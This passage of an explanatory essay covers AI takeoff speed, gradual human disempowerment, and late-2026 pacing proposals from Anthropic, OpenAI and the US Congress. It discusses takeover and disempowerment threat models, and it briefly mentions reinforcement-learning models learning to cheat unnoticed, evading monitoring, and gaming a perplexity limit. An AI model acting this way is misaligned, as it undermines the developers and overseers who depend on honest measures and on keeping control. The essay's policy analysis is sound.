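For this to work, developers would have to get the system's aims right before the jump, since they might not be able to correct it afterwards. They would also have to decide whose wishes it should follow. A system that served one president could repair a constitution or remove the constitution's limits on the president. Most voters couldn't tell whether a reform was as good as the system claimed.

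According to Shah, Christiano has the more modest aim that the next AI systems start out no worse off than people are today, and then manage the handover to their own successors. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of going well, the chance that 20 handovers all go well is 82 percent. A single big jump would need only one handover, but people would have far less reason to think it had a 99 percent chance of success.

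### Losing control without a jump

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and no system rebelled. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people like them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, people keep their votes but lose the bargaining power that made governments pay attention to them.

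Losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would try hard to please them, and AI-written news and entertainment could make the arrangement seem natural.

Tax revenue is one example of how this could happen with little notice. The US government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individuals, through income and payroll taxes. If that share fell by a tenth of its value each year, it would drop from 80 to about 10 percent in 20 years. No single year's drop would look like an emergency, so the decline might never become a major election issue. A sudden jump might at least alarm people into resisting.

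Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that people would plausibly lose power to AI if developers could cheaply make each system do what its designers intended. People could then ask their AI advisers whether they were losing power and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues replied that advice doesn't remove competition. A shop owner's adviser may tell her that replacing staff with AI weakens democracy in the long run, but she will go bankrupt if she keeps her staff while her rivals replace theirs.

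Others reply that people could own the AI systems and live on the profits. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still have great political influence. But younger voters tolerate generous pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas people who run AI companies don't expect to become unemployed. People's shares would also be safe only if the government remained able and willing to protect them.

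Narayanan would stop the process earlier. He calls a world where AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI has good aims, and he wants policy to prevent it. He compares future office workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but decide where the load goes. His policy is the best answer if governments can enforce it. A country that required human managers would have to accept slower companies, perhaps for decades, while its competitors did not.

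Kulveit and colleagues show that a slow change gives people an opportunity to keep their influence, but that they still have to use it. They don't prove that people will lose their influence, because voters could notice the change and pass laws against it.

### Time to notice, decide and act

Two recent emergencies show that having time to respond depends little on whether a change is smooth. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would all reach "00" at midnight on 1 January 2000. The change was abrupt, but everybody knew the date. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Covid-19 spread smoothly, but in parts of Europe in March 2020 infections doubled about every three days, so a government that took one more week to decide faced about five times as many infections.

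Both cases depend on whether people can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before it is too late. How much time they need depends on who has to act. Shah told AI Impacts that takeoff could be gradual without being slow "in calendar time". Gradual progress may be enough for a company's engineers, if they can hold back each new system until they have fixed the last one, but not for a legislature, which needs months however small the steps are. The reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe needs decades.

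Optimistic arguments based on trade, property rights and the decline of violence may fail even if the transition takes decades, because they assume that the strong will go on needing other people, or at least fearing them. A slow transition wouldn't make that assumption true, but it would give people time to secure a share of AI's profits and a say in how governments use it while their work is still worth paying for.

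## Proposals to limit the size of each step in AI capability

If people can cope with AI only while it improves in small steps, developers or governments could try to keep the steps small. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to do this, which they call pacing. Any such limit needs something to measure and somebody who can check it. It also has to deal with companies and countries that don't join, and it has to work faster than AI changes.

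### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to slow AI development enough to stay safe, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to the passage on the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision.

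The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The figure is so small because Anthropic has put off a training run but not its research. For six weeks its staff and its existing models go on looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given with later research. Suppose, for illustration, that this help would have made research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs

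42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of research

Lifland thinks the forecasters' model slightly underestimates the delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because a company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. Anthropic's security engineers also get six extra weeks, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

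A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The move could matter more than the delay, because it slows the research itself. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

### A waiting period for each new model

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it substantially.

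A waiting period sets a minimum time between rounds of improvement, so it rules out the runaway in which infinitely many rounds fit into a few years. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows up to four. Training and testing also take time, so the real numbers would be lower.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These delays are longer than the two to three days from postponing pretraining because the company goes without its newest model's help in every round instead of just once.

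The waiting period limits how often a step can happen, but not how large it can be. Amodei's legal version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to decide what counts as significant. A company could call a 5 percent improvement minor, but fifteen of them in a row would more than double a model's capability. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement and starts in January 2027.

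Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not what its researchers do with the model beforehand. Amodei therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluation group METR tried something similar for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. As a result, readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

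Anthropic's promises bind only Anthropic. Amodei hopes rivals will copy them, partly because he asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead by example also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

A law would cover every company in the United States, but not those in China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of up to five months would therefore use up much, but perhaps not all, of that lead, and he would protect the rest by restricting exports to China. The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead. It would rather pause AI research as soon as possible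 and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The two plans differ mainly because Amodei expects safety work to take much less time.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it vastly exceeds human understanding. This is a reason to doubt that people could safely leave their institutions to a superintelligence that shared their goals.

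The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if companies have to stop until they meet a standard, but fair if they can raise the limit whenever they reach it.

Altman and Brockman point to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for a yardstick. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

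Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) adds that OpenAI measured perplexity on its own source code.

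The main attraction of this measure is that researchers can often predict a large model's loss from smaller ones, so a company could check before an expensive run whether the result would probably cross a limit. Deciding where to set the limit is much harder. A fall in loss from 2.7 to 2.1 took AI from simple conversation to research mathematics, and Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Negotiators who chose 0.70 as the limit would be guessing what AI could do on either side of it.

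Perplexity also doesn't measure how far AI exceeds human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people. By this measure, AI passed us years ago, when it was still much worse than us at most work.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of the figures, including each model's score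 on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3.

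A limit on loss would have left much of AI's recent progress unrestricted. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's loss, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of those gains.

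Kaplan also objects that companies could change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a company trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and it passes any test meant to catch models that predict too well. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

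Even honest figures are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how fast the figures fall. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily prepare a common test. They add that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies comply.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that gets rewards for results can learn to cheat in ways its developers don't notice. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into AI that fully automates AI research. Such AI could probably build even better systems without crossing the limit.

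The limit could even cause a jump. Suppose better methods would let a company double a model's capability every six months, but an agreement stops it from training better models for two years. If its researchers keep improving the methods and the agreement then collapses, the company's next model could be 16 times as capable as its last. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and give them to someone outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would provide more time and companies could raise the limit gradually, but they would strongly prefer a version that also restricted research into training methods.

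Kaplan would rather track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but harder for outsiders to check. METR's assessment at Anthropic covered the speed-up of research, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence about it.

Companies that refused to join would also be a problem. If American companies stopped at an agreed loss, Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind them could reach the same loss within about a year and continue past it. The American companies would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

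### Limits set by law

A government can require every company within its borders to accept a limit, so that none gains an advantage by refusing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the federal government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would not have to rely on what the companies publish. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

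Officials would still have to choose a measure. Rules based on training computation are already becoming outdated, as Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that.

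Eighteen months is also a long time at the current pace. AI's leap on the Remote Labor Index took 13 months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Even if Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A company that kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait could complete up to 39 rounds of improvement by then.

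Once a law is in force, however, an agency could change a limit much faster than Congress could. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, officials could lengthen the waiting period without new legislation. They would need clear powers and a quick way to hear objections, or a company could finish its next model while they were still arguing about the previous one.

### The antitrust suit

Companies could agree on limits sooner than Congress could pass them, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to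 wait for one.

American law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, and even to match what its rivals are doing, as long as they have not agreed to it. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore fairly safe legally. OpenAI's common limits are riskier, although Kaplan says each company could adopt them individually. A promise to stop if rivals stop would do the most to reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint, but it also looks the most like an agreement.

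An agreement made for safety may still break competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court did not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could reply that they are agreeing on a safety standard rather than on prices, which courts have often allowed. That reply would be more convincing for a shared test than for a promise to stop improving their products.

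In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could arrive much sooner than a law and would show companies which talks the government considers acceptable, but it would not stop subscribers from suing.
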